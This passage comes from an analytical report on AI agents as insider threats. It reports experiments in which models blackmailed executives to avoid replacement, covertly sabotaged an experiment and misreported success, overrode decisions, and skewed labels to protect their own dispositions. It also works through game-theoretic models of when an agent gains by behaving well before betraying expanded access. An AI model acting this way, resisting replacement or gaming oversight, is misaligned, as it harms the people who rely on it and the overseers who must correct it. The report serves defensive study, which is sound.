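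The critical path fits AI agents less closely on timing. A person's troubles usually build up over months or years, whereas each model received the whole story in one batch of emails. The experiments therefore show that a sudden trigger can lead to harmful behaviour, but not that agents progress towards it gradually.

### How contrived were the scenarios?

Critics can fairly object that the experiments were built to produce bad behaviour, and Anthropic admits they were. Its researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make harm more likely in two Claude models. They also closed off the alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached, and that any successor would agree with him. The affair and the replacement appeared close together in a small set of emails, which may have made blackmail look like the obvious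 next step in a story.

An operator should therefore not read 96% as the chance that a real agent will blackmail someone. That chance also depends on how often an agent faces a situation like the one tested, which the experiments didn't measure. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use when it published the experiments.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In 500 runs of one version of its blackmail test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. It gave no verdict in 13.8% of runs. Even if all the runs without a verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, so raising the question seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. Anthropic suggests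 that models might misbehave more in real situations than in its tests. That is possible, but what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

### What newer models do

According to *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. It is hard to know how much of this is due to a change in the models and how much to familiarity with the test. According to a passage from Haiku 4.5's system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic did not publish full results for that model because it had often written that it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

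The training experiments are more informative. Researchers first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%. The researchers then got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data by using very different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. A model that had only learned to recognise the test would probably not have improved in this way.

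At least one newer model from another developer still fails the blackmail scenario. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how far AI assistants trust their users, includes October 2026 results on this scenario for six models that anyone can download. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs, and the other five never did. Several of those five are small or fairly old, so their 0% rates may partly reflect a lack of skill.

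Lynch and colleagues also tried new scenarios, including one in which an agent has spent two months on a fictional AI company's research project. The agent has objected to the next experiment because of its possible effect on the AI model being studied. The project leader has overruled the agent and restricted its posting in the team's discussion channel. Twelve models each played this agent 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. In one of the covert runs, it reported that the experiment had succeeded and admitted interfering only when the project leader questioned it directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did.

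Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, but they told the team what they had done, which a human saboteur would rarely do. This openness makes the agents easier to deal with, but an operator still has a problem if an agent overrides decisions it dislikes.

This scenario resembles how people become disgruntled more closely than the blackmail test does, because the agent loses an argument and then loses some of its freedom. But the rates can't show which of the two mattered. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they were searching for failures, and that 20 runs are too few to rank the models.

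A real case, the MJ Rathbun incident, has some of the same features. A volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. If a human contributor had done this, colleagues would probably call it a grudge.

### Do agents turn bad before they leave?

Many human insiders do their damage around the time they leave. In early 2025, Martin and Mercer saw "no obvious read-across" from this pattern to AI. They argued that language models are not self-aware, so an agent is unlikely to become hostile solely because its operator is about to retire it. They also doubted that an agent could keep causing harm after its removal, as a former employee can.

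The 2025 experiments count against the first part of this claim. In the version where the only pressure was the threat of replacement, the emails stated that the new model had the same priorities and was better at the job. Twelve of the 16 models still used blackmail at least once, and nine did so in a quarter or more of their runs. The behaviour appeared whether or not the models were self-aware or had feelings about being replaced.

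Martin and Mercer may still be right that disaffection didn't cause the behaviour. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, others that they had served the company well and so shutting them down must be a mistake, and some that the new system might not really have the same goals. Anthropic could not say which of these explained the behaviour. Since recent Claude models score zero on the same test, misbehaving before being replaced may be a fault of particular models rather than a general feature of AI agents. Operators should probably test for it before they let an agent read about its own replacement.

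The second part of the claim holds up better. A dismissed employee still has knowledge and resentment to act on, whereas an agent can do nothing more once an operator revokes its credentials and stops the program. The exception is an agent that has already left something behind, such as a scheduled task or a second account, as the fictional administrator Ian Archer did.

### Many copies, one disposition

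A workforce of AI agents can fail in a way that a human workforce almost never does, although Pistillo and colleagues call the risks from AI and human insiders functionally indistinguishable. If fifty employees each independently have a 1% chance of turning against their employer this year, the employer should expect half a case on average, and it's practically impossible for all fifty to turn. If the employer instead uses fifty copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, and there is a 1% chance that something triggers the flaw in all of them this year, the average is still half a case, but all fifty cases would happen at once.

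Copies of the same model do not always behave identically, because a model's output is partly random. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in some runs of the sabotage scenario and openly in others. However, copies can fail in the same way without communicating. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same exercise.

Models from one developer may also share dispositions. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 records and asked whether the Claude model in each had followed an instruction. It had always refused for ethical reasons, so the right answer was always no. The researchers told the judging models that a "non-compliant" label would help to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models then gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to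 3%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 made this mistake in 1% to 14% of cases. The records concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other developers' models might make such errors on different issues. Still, an operator who uses one model to check another should not assume that their errors are independent.

Shared dispositions also make agents easier to study, because testing one copy gives evidence about all the others. Martin and Mercer note that language models are "endlessly patient" and that testers can run a very large number of trials in a day, whereas nobody could put an employee through the same crisis 500 times. An operator can also record every action an agent takes through the operator's systems. Recording a person this thoroughly would be impractical and often illegal.

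Complete records are useful only if someone searches the relevant ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for cases like the ones it reported in July 2026, but missed a set that included another incident, from January. The company found that incident in August, then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

### Punishment and loyalty

Employers deter human insiders partly through the fear of dismissal or prison. Martin and Mercer's list of security measures for AI gives decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary action. But the threat of replacement was one of the pressures that led models to blackmail in 2025. Threatening those models with decommissioning could therefore have provoked the behaviour it was meant to deter.

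Loyalty to colleagues is not much help with AI agents either. People depend on their relationships, and an employee may hold back from sabotage because it would hurt friends at work. Martin and Mercer see no such dependence in current AI systems, even those that work in teams. They suggest aiming deterrence at outsiders instead, by convincing them that any attempt to manipulate an agent will fail and become public.

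An agent also lacks many of the human reasons for betrayal because it has no personal life. It has no gambling debts, and no foreign relatives whom a hostile state could threaten. If it behaves badly, its developer can change its dispositions through further training, which no employer can do to a person.

### A new model behind an old account

An employee may change over the years but remains the same person, whereas an operator can replace the model behind an agent while the account keeps its name, credentials and permissions. The new model would then have the trust and access given to the old one, without a track record of its own.

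In the 2025 results, an operator who moved from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 and then to Sonnet 4 could have predicted little about each model from the one before. With only the threat of replacement, their blackmail rates were 63%, 1% and 25%, and their espionage rates were 100%, 4% and 17%.

Martin and Mercer warn that operators may examine an upgrade less closely than they did the original system. Operators may not know about the change, since a provider can alter part of a commercial AI system without telling its customers. Well-meaning staff can also change how an agent behaves by gradually editing its instructions, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot".

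An operator who has the model's files can at least check that they have not changed. With a closed commercial model, the provider keeps the files, so the operator cannot check them. The *Systematic Survey* proposes that providers issue a certificate that ties a model's name to a specific version. The certificate would show announced changes and discourage secret ones, but operators would still have to trust the provider.

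### Can a test before deployment catch an AI insider?

The same survey makes the much stronger claim that "no pre-deployment evaluation" can detect an "agentic insider threat", which it describes as an agent that passes its safety tests, behaves correctly under observation and goes wrong only in new conditions. Its argument is that such an agent "by definition" behaves correctly under evaluation.

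This claim is true by definition, because an agent no longer counts as an agentic insider threat once a test exposes its misalignment. No test result could contradict the claim, so we can't infer from it how many misaligned agents a good test would catch. The survey also recommends adversarial training and the study of a model's internal workings to counter hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. This weakens its case, since developers can do both before deployment.

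Auditors have caught some misaligned models in trials. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three saboteurs and did not flag two harmless models. An automated auditor that Anthropic described in 2025 found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

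These trials were easier than catching a patient infiltrator, who would hide what it was doing. Nobody had trained the three saboteurs to do that. Examining a model's internal activity might help, since this doesn't rely on the model misbehaving during the test. In 2024, Anthropic studied a model trained to write insecure code when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. A simple detector used the model's internal activity to separate, almost perfectly, the questions that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't. Anthropic did not know whether this would work on deception that had arisen naturally.

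The best evidence for the survey's position is Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 system card rated the model's behaviour as roughly equal to Opus 4.8's and better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

But once researchers knew what behavior to look for, they could build a test to detect it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs in a simulated version of its incident, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added a similar exercise to its pre-release testing.

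If an agent becomes misaligned because of something it stores in its memory months after deployment, an earlier test could at most show that it was susceptible. This is one of the survey's reasons for recommending continuous monitoring. The recommendation is sound, and it depends only on the weaker claim that tests before deployment will miss some misaligned agents.

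## When does it pay to behave well first and misuse access later?

A misaligned agent that passes testing has little reason to misuse its access in the first week if it can expect much better access later. Economists have modelled this choice between misbehaving now and waiting, as people and firms face it, since the 1980s. Their models assume that everyone knows what they want and works out the best way to get it, which is a strong assumption about an AI agent.

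In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to rely on another person without knowing if that person is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can make the same promises as a friend, so only actions can show that someone is reliable. But an enemy also has a reason to act reliably at first, because someone who has built credibility by giving accurate information or doing useful work can do more damage with a later betrayal. Sobel also describes when betrayal is worth the loss of that reputation.

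### Imitating an honest agent

An enemy can pass for a friend only if the other side thinks it might be one. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that even a small perceived chance is enough. In their model, a company faces a possible rival in each of many markets, one after another. If a rival enters, the company can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. An ordinary company would rather share, and would certainly do so in the last market, where there are no later rivals to deter. A reputation for toughness is therefore worthless in the second-to-last market, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

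This changes if the rivals think the company might enjoy price wars. In one example, they put the chance at 10%, and a rival gains as much from entering peacefully as it loses in a price war. An ordinary company would then fight any rival until only four markets were left, whether it had started with ten or a thousand. The rivals know this and stay out until the last three. By the same formula, if the chance were only 1%, the company would keep pretending to enjoy price wars until the last seven.

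A strategic agent can imitate an honest one for the same reason. Its operator only has to believe that this agent might be honest, not that most agents are. The model also suggests that the agent should stop imitating once it has little left to gain from doing so. An agent that knows when it will be retired therefore has less reason to behave well as the date gets closer.

*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) models how good behaviour affects reputation when the return from keeping a good reputation rises and falls publicly. When the return is high, good and bad types behave alike, so good behaviour doesn't help tell them apart. Reputation improves only when someone keeps behaving well after the return has fallen to a new low, because some bad types would have given up by then. For example, an oil company's environmental spending is stronger evidence of commitment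 in a slump than in a boom. Similarly, good conduct from an AI agent that expects a promotion next week is probably weak evidence that it is trustworthy.

### The betrayal condition

In most of these models, misuse is worthwhile when its immediate gain exceeds the discounted value of continuing honestly plus any expected penalties.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives how much a payoff of 1 next period is worth today. A low discount factor can mean that the agent is impatient or that the relationship may not last. If an operator has a 5% chance of replacing an agent in any period, the agent's discount factor can't be higher than 0.95, however patient it is.

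*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) gives a simple version. A seller can put effort into a good product or deliver a worthless one, and customers learn which only after paying. Suppose the product sells for 1 and the effort costs 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest trade earns 0.5 a period, for a discounted total of 10. Cheating earns 1 once, after which nobody buys again. The seller therefore stays honest, and would cheat only if the discount factor fell below 0.5.

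Lowering the stakes can leave cheating just as attractive. Cabral also describes a borrower who can either repay a loan and borrow again or run off with the money. If the borrower's honest profit is proportional to the loan, halving the loan halves both the gain from running off and the reward for repaying, so someone who would run off with a million dollars would also run off with a thousand.

Restricting access therefore deters misuse only if it reduces the gain from misuse more than it reduces the value of honest work. This is probably true of many software permissions. A coding agent that can't publish releases can still do most of its job but can do much less harm.

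### A worked example

Suppose an agent values each period of honest service at 1 and has a discount factor of 0.95. Honest service forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. The agent starts at access level 1, and its operator promotes it after every 10 honest periods until it reaches level 3. Misuse ends the relationship and yields 5 at level 1, 15 at level 2 and 100 at level 3.

| Plan | Value of honest work | Value of misuse | Total |
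|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse access at once, at level 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Work for 10 periods, then misuse level 2 | 8.03 | 8.98 | 17.01 |
| Work for 20 periods, then misuse level 3 | 12.83 | 35.85 | 48.68 |
| Stay honest forever | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The agent's best plan is to behave well for 20 periods and then betray the operator. If access stops at level 2, its best plan is never to betray, because 17.01 is less than 20. The agent has the same preferences in both cases, and its first 20 periods look the same apart from the second promotion.

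A longer probation would not change the agent's decision. The value of working for *n* periods and then misusing access is 20 + 0.95ⁿ × (gain − 20), which exceeds 20 whenever the gain does. If the operator required 100 honest periods at each level, the plan would be worth barely more than honesty, but the agent would still betray in the end. The threshold is the same in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob* (Kreps, 2018), where a partner who benefits from honest dealing betrays if his gain exceeds 1/(1 − discount factor), which is 20 for a discount factor of 0.95.

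To deter this agent without limiting its access, the operator would have to reduce its expected gain at level 3 from 100 to below 20. A penalty worth more than 80 to the agent would do this. A monitor that stopped more than 80% of attempts would also work, provided that a failed attempt also ended the relationship.

An agent waits before misusing its access only if it is patient enough to work for a promotion but not so patient that it prefers honest work to the prize. With a discount factor of 0.7, staying honest forever is worth only 3.3, so the agent takes the 5 at once. At 0.995, staying honest is worth 200, and the agent never betrays, even at level 3. Replacing agents often would lower their discount factor, making a long wait less attractive but also giving them less to lose by misusing their access today.

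### Starting small

In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure whether they can trust each other choose together how much is at stake. They generally do best to start small and let the stakes grow. This quickly separates trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start.

Kreps wanted to know what happens when some bad partners are worse than others. In his model, Alice decides how much to trust Bob in each period. The worst kind of Bob dislikes honest work but wants Alice's trust so that he can betray it, which he can do only once because she never deals with him again. Alice would like to trust Bob very little at first and completely in the second period, but then the worst kind would wait until the second period to betray her. She has to raise her trust slowly enough that waiting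 isn't worth it to him.

How fast trust must grow to keep Bob waiting depends on his patience and on how much he gains from betrayal compared with what he loses by working honestly. Kreps shows that Bob waits another period only if trust will grow by a factor of more than (1 + 1/*B*) divided by his discount factor, where *B* is the gain divided by the loss. The table gives the growth per period that would persuade different versions of Bob to wait.

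| Gain from betrayal, relative to the cost of honest work | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111% | 150% |
| 10 | 16% | 38% |
| 100 | 6% | 26% |

If Alice raises her trust by 20% a period, every Bob in the right-hand column betrays her immediately, when it does her the least harm. The more patient Bob with little to gain does the same. The other two patient Bobs behave perfectly until her trust has almost stopped growing. Starting small therefore exposes impatient bad partners but can miss patient ones, who do the most damage. This might explain why whoever was behind "Jia Tan" waited more than a year after gaining the power to change XZ Utils, since their control over the project was still growing.

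Alice can also catch patient Bobs if she extends trust slowly enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, no dishonest Bob will wait to misuse his access if trust grows by less than about 5% a period, however much he stands to gain. But Alice then gets little from an honest Bob for a long time. Access to computer systems also tends to increase in jumps. In the worked example, moving from level 2 to level 3 raises the gain from misuse from 15 to 100, equivalent to ten periods of 21% growth.

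Slow growth works on this kind of Bob because he loses something by working honestly. Suppose the agent in the worked example lost 1 per period from honest work instead of gaining 1. It would still wait for level 3 if promotions came every 10 periods, but if they came every 16, it would take the 5 immediately. A long probation can therefore expose an agent that loses something by doing its job, but it only delays misuse by one that benefits from the job.

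Alice also has to keep to her schedule, and Kreps admits it is hard to believe that she would. Once the impatient Bobs have gone, she will be tempted to speed up, and a Bob who expects this will wait for her to do so. Kreps suggests that an employer that deals with many Bobs might keep to its schedule to protect its reputation for doing so. An operator with hundreds of agents is in a similar position, although its managers may be under pressure to give a useful agent more access sooner.

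### Markets for AI agents

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to markets in which AI agents sell services and handle customers' money. In the model, an agent's reputation has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. Together these determine the entrusted volume, which is how much business customers give the agent. An agent gets no business if it has a perfect rating but no history, or a long history of terrible ratings.

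In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes a share of everything customers have entrusted to it. If it takes the money, it can either pay a fixed cost to start again under a new identity with almost no reputation, or keep its old name with a worse rating. The market can also require a deposit proportional to volume, which the agent forfeits if it misbehaves.

A better reputation makes honest work more profitable, but it also lets an agent steal more. Which effect is larger can depend on how much the agent values future income. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, the agent earns a 6% fee and can steal 70% of what it handles. If its reputation changes very slowly and its discount factor is 0.9, each dollar of volume is worth 60 cents in future fees and 70 cents if stolen, so theft becomes more tempting as the agent becomes more trusted. With the other baseline figures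 and no deposit, their formula implies that theft becomes more profitable than honest work when the agent handles about 45% of the maximum volume. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same fees are worth $1.20, so honest work is always more profitable.

When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically with a discount factor of 0.9, a large enough deposit made theft unprofitable at every level of reputation. But deposits tie up money that could earn a return elsewhere, which makes honest work less profitable, and in the model honest agents respond by putting in less effort. If the lost return is large enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to steal for an agent with a very good reputation, although in the simplest version of the model this never leads an honest agent to steal.

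An agent's incentive to misbehave also depends on what happens to it afterwards. It has less to lose if it can keep its name and part of its reputation than if it must start again. Having to start again deters misconduct only if it is a setback, and in many of these markets it isn't. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier but does not tie that identifier to a person or company that anyone could hold responsible.

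The customers in this model naively decide how much business to give an agent from its ratings and history, without considering whether a good reputation has made theft more tempting. Customers who did consider this might entrust less to the best-rated agents, which would reduce both the temptation to steal and the reward for being honest.

### Cheating in online markets

In a value-imbalance attack, a seller is honest in small sales and then cheats in a large one. Gaur and Sharma (2011), in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, argue that rating systems are vulnerable to this attack if they ignore the value of each sale. They describe eBay's system at the time as adding one point for a positive rating and subtracting one for a negative rating. A seller could earn a good score by selling phone cases and then use it to sell a laptop that didn't exist.

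Gaur and Sharma propose making each change in reputation proportional to the value of the sale, which they say removes any benefit from the attack. That claim seems too optimistic, since a seller who plans to disappear won't care how far their score falls. But the rule does make a good reputation harder to build, because the seller must first complete honest sales of real value.

Another pattern is to cheat and then exit suddenly. Cabral notes that if anyone can create a new name for free, a seller's best strategy is to sell a bad product at a high price, abandon the name and come back under another one. Customers who expect this won't pay a high price to anyone, so honest sellers suffer too. To prevent this, a new name has to cost something. In the earlier example, where effort costs 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.95, a cost of about 0.53 is enough. The cost can take almost any form, such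 as an advertising campaign or a period of low prices. Gaur and Sharma get a similar effect by starting every new seller with no reputation.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the term "last-mile betrayal" for an AI agent that builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. They recommend keeping a record of each agent's conduct for others to consult, but warn that this fails if an agent can return under a new identity. They also advise treating every unfamiliar agent on the open internet as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems.

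Sudden exits are probably less of a problem inside an organisation, because the operator normally decides which accounts exist. Value imbalance is more relevant. An operator that counts a coding agent's accepted changes without considering how much damage each could have done makes the same mistake as a rating system that ignores prices.

### Does betrayal pay in simulations?

Thottungal Valapu, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested a reputation system for companies that make and sell computer chips in *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance*. A company gains reputation in proportion to the value of its sales and loses a fixed fraction of its reputation for each defective chip.

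Thottungal Valapu and colleagues compared three kinds of company over a million simulated transactions. Honest companies had a defect rate of 0.1%, and malicious ones had a rate of 0.15% or 0.2%. The third kind behaved honestly for the first 500,000 transactions and maliciously for the rest. By the end, these companies had roughly the same reputation as those that had been malicious all along. The researchers conclude that behaving well first brings no long-term advantage.

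This result is useful for understanding gradual cheating, but it does not cover a single high-stakes act. At the higher malicious rate, a company that turned bad would sell about 1,000 defective chips in the second half of the simulation instead of 500. Because it keeps trading, there is plenty of time to detect the change, but a saboteur might need to sell only one chip. The paper warns of chips with hidden malicious circuits, but the scoring system treats such a chip the same as one that merely fails. In the settings tested, one defect appears to lower a company's reputation by about 1% or less.

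The simulation also measures reputation but not what the company gains from betrayal, so it cannot show whether betrayal is profitable. In the worked example, betrayal is worthwhile even though the agent's reputation is zero afterwards. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues accept that their system leaves some short-term risk and suggest reducing it with harsher penalties. These would help the system catch gradual cheats sooner but would not deter anyone who needs only one transaction.

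### What if an agent doesn't care about its future?

All these models apply only to someone who prefers some outcomes to others, keeps those preferences over time and cares about what happens later. An AI agent may not fit this description. Its behaviour can change with the wording of its instructions, and it may remember nothing about its last task. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI agent also faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's rules. If so, the idea of a discount factor may not apply to an agent.

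The figures in the worked example are invented, and an operator has no obvious way to measure the real ones. Even the gain from misuse is hard to guess, because it depends on the agent's goal rather than the operator's loss. An agent might have no use for the access its operator worries about most.

The objection is weaker when a person controls the agent. Gatta and colleagues' model also covers whoever controls an agent, and a contractor who plants one in a client's network has ordinary human preferences. They can wait for a better opportunity, and they can also lose a deposit or go to prison.

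An operator can't rely on the prospect of promotion to deter misuse by an agent that acts on its own and places no value on future access. But such an agent also has no reason to wait for a promotion. If it is inclined to misuse its access, it will probably do so early, when it can do less harm.

An agent that cares about some future outcome but gains nothing from its assigned work is more worrying. The worked example assumed that honest service was worth 1 a period to the agent. The results change if honest service is worth nothing or gets in the way of the agent's goal.

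| Value of honest work per period | If access can reach level 3 | If access stops at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits 20 periods, then takes 100 | Never betrays |
| 0 | Waits 20 periods, then takes 100 | Waits 10 periods, then takes 15 |
| −1 | Waits 20 periods, then takes 100 | Takes 5 at once |

Capping access at level 2 prevents the betrayal only if the agent values its work. In the other two cases the agent still betrays, but it can take at most 15. This favors limiting access over relying on incentives, because the limit reduces the possible damage whatever the agent wants.

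The same pattern could appear without any planning. Suppose training left an agent with a tendency to misuse only very powerful permissions. The agent would work faultlessly at levels 1 and 2, and its operator would promote it. It would not be a strategic agent, because it would not be behaving well in order to gain anything.

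## What does a clean operating record prove?

An operator that gives an agent more access after months of faultless work is using the agent's record to predict what it will do with that access. A clean record, meaning a history of observed work with no detected misuse, is good evidence that an agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a better opportunity to misuse its access.

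### How a record becomes access

In Utah, an AI system can be allowed, based on its record, to prescribe medicine before a doctor reviews the case. In autumn 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of an app that prescribes acne treatments. The app uses photographs of the patient's face and a medical history to choose from a short list of treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes the same stages but counts prescriptions instead of patients.

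Nolla's AI stops needing review but gains no new powers. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its exemption for any service outside its proposal. The AI can't move on to pills or severe acne after a good first month, so its later work should closely resemble the work physicians checked.

Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, has explicit pass marks. The policy office's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* explains that a clinician reviews the first 250 requests before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by random monthly checks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the AI must agree with clinicians in more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the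 second. These standards are demanding, but with only 250 cases, an AI could pass the first stage by luck. One that clinicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would still pass it about one time in eight.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, though each check of a random sample still adds evidence. The objection is stronger for rare and serious failures, because a physician who reads one prescription in twenty will probably miss the only dangerous one.

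Most people who use agents decide informally how much to trust them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they had stopped approving each step and instead stepped in when something went wrong.

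These figures may overstate how much individual users changed their minds. Some people probably just took a while to adjust the settings, and those who had a bad experience may have left before their 750th session.

Trust also seems to carry over from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, even though Anthropic released new models during that period. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust was one of several causes. If users had judged each new model only on its own record, their trust should have dropped after each release.

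Since August 2026, an automated check, instead of the user, has approved each action by default for new users on several of Claude Code's paid plans. These users therefore delegate a good deal before they have any experience with the agent.

### The rule of three

If Nolla's AI treats 500 patients and physicians find nothing wrong, its failure rate could still be above zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitors. If none of 100 such patients has a cardiac arrest, the risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are too few to conclude that it is zero.

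Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how high the failure rate could be despite a clean record. If there are no failures in *n* independent and similar trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 trials and 0.6% after 500.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

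A bound of 0.6% means only that the record makes higher failure rates implausible. The agent may fail far less often, or never. An AI that harmed one patient in 200, a rate of 0.5%, would get through 500 patients without harming anyone about 8% of the time.

Stronger assurance requires many more trials. An operator who wants a bound of one in 1,000 needs 3,000 clean trials, and one who wants a bound of one in a million needs 3 million. Only checked trials count. If Nolla's physicians sampled 25 prescriptions a week for 40 weeks and found no problems, they would add 1,000 trials to the first 500 and lower the bound to 0.2%, however many prescriptions the AI had issued during those weeks.

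The operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about 20 of every 500 prescriptions, so the record could be clean only if a failure meant something worse than a disagreement, such as an injury.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that future tasks will resemble past ones, that the same system does all of them, and that someone would notice a failure. Operators of AI agents often can't count on any of these. The table gives the bound after 500 apparently clean tasks in several invented situations, using catch rates from an experiment described below.

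| Situation | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.6% |
| Reviewers catch half of all failures | 1.2% |
| Reviewers catch 13.6% of failures | 4.4% |
| A new model took over for the last 50 tasks | 5.8% |
| Reviewers catch 5% of failures | 12% |
| The 500 tasks were ten tasks, each repeated 50 times with the same result | 26% |

The last row is about independence. An agent that can handle a particular request once can probably handle it again, so repeats add little evidence. Many office tasks are routine, so an agent can build a long record without meeting many situations where it might fail.

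Changes in the work are often a bigger problem. If a coding agent has merged 500 small fixes without a fault but has never released software, the rule of three gives no bound on its failure rate for releases. The fixes are still some evidence, since an agent that writes careful fixes is probably more careful about releases too. But how much they count depends on how similar the two jobs are, which is a judgement that can't be made from the number of fixes.

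The bound doesn't account for how much harm each failure does, so higher stakes are a problem even if the failure rate stays the same. A rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for acne cream, where the usual remedy is to stop using it, but it would be alarming for software releases that reach every customer.

A model update can also make much of a record obsolete. For simple mistakes, an operator can often reasonably assume that the new model is at least as reliable as the old one. But successive Claude models behaved very differently in the blackmail and espionage tests described earlier. An operator who doesn't want to assume that the new model behaves like the old one has to start a new record from the day of the update.

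Unseen failures may be the hardest problem to correct, because they make a record look better. If reviewers catch a fraction *d* of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*n* × *d*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this fraction for people approving a coding agent's commands. A research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

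The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. But its data from ordinary use are consistent with the finding. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are presumably harmless. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

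These catch rates shouldn't be applied to Nolla's physicians, who are doing a different and more familiar task. But the general danger is the same, because a reviewer who has seen 400 good prescriptions expects the next one to be good. Because of this trust trap, the later part of a clean record may be weaker evidence than the earlier part.

### How much operation would be enough?

Engineers met these limits long before anyone deployed AI agents. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy a passenger aircraft to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from operation alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years for one computer.

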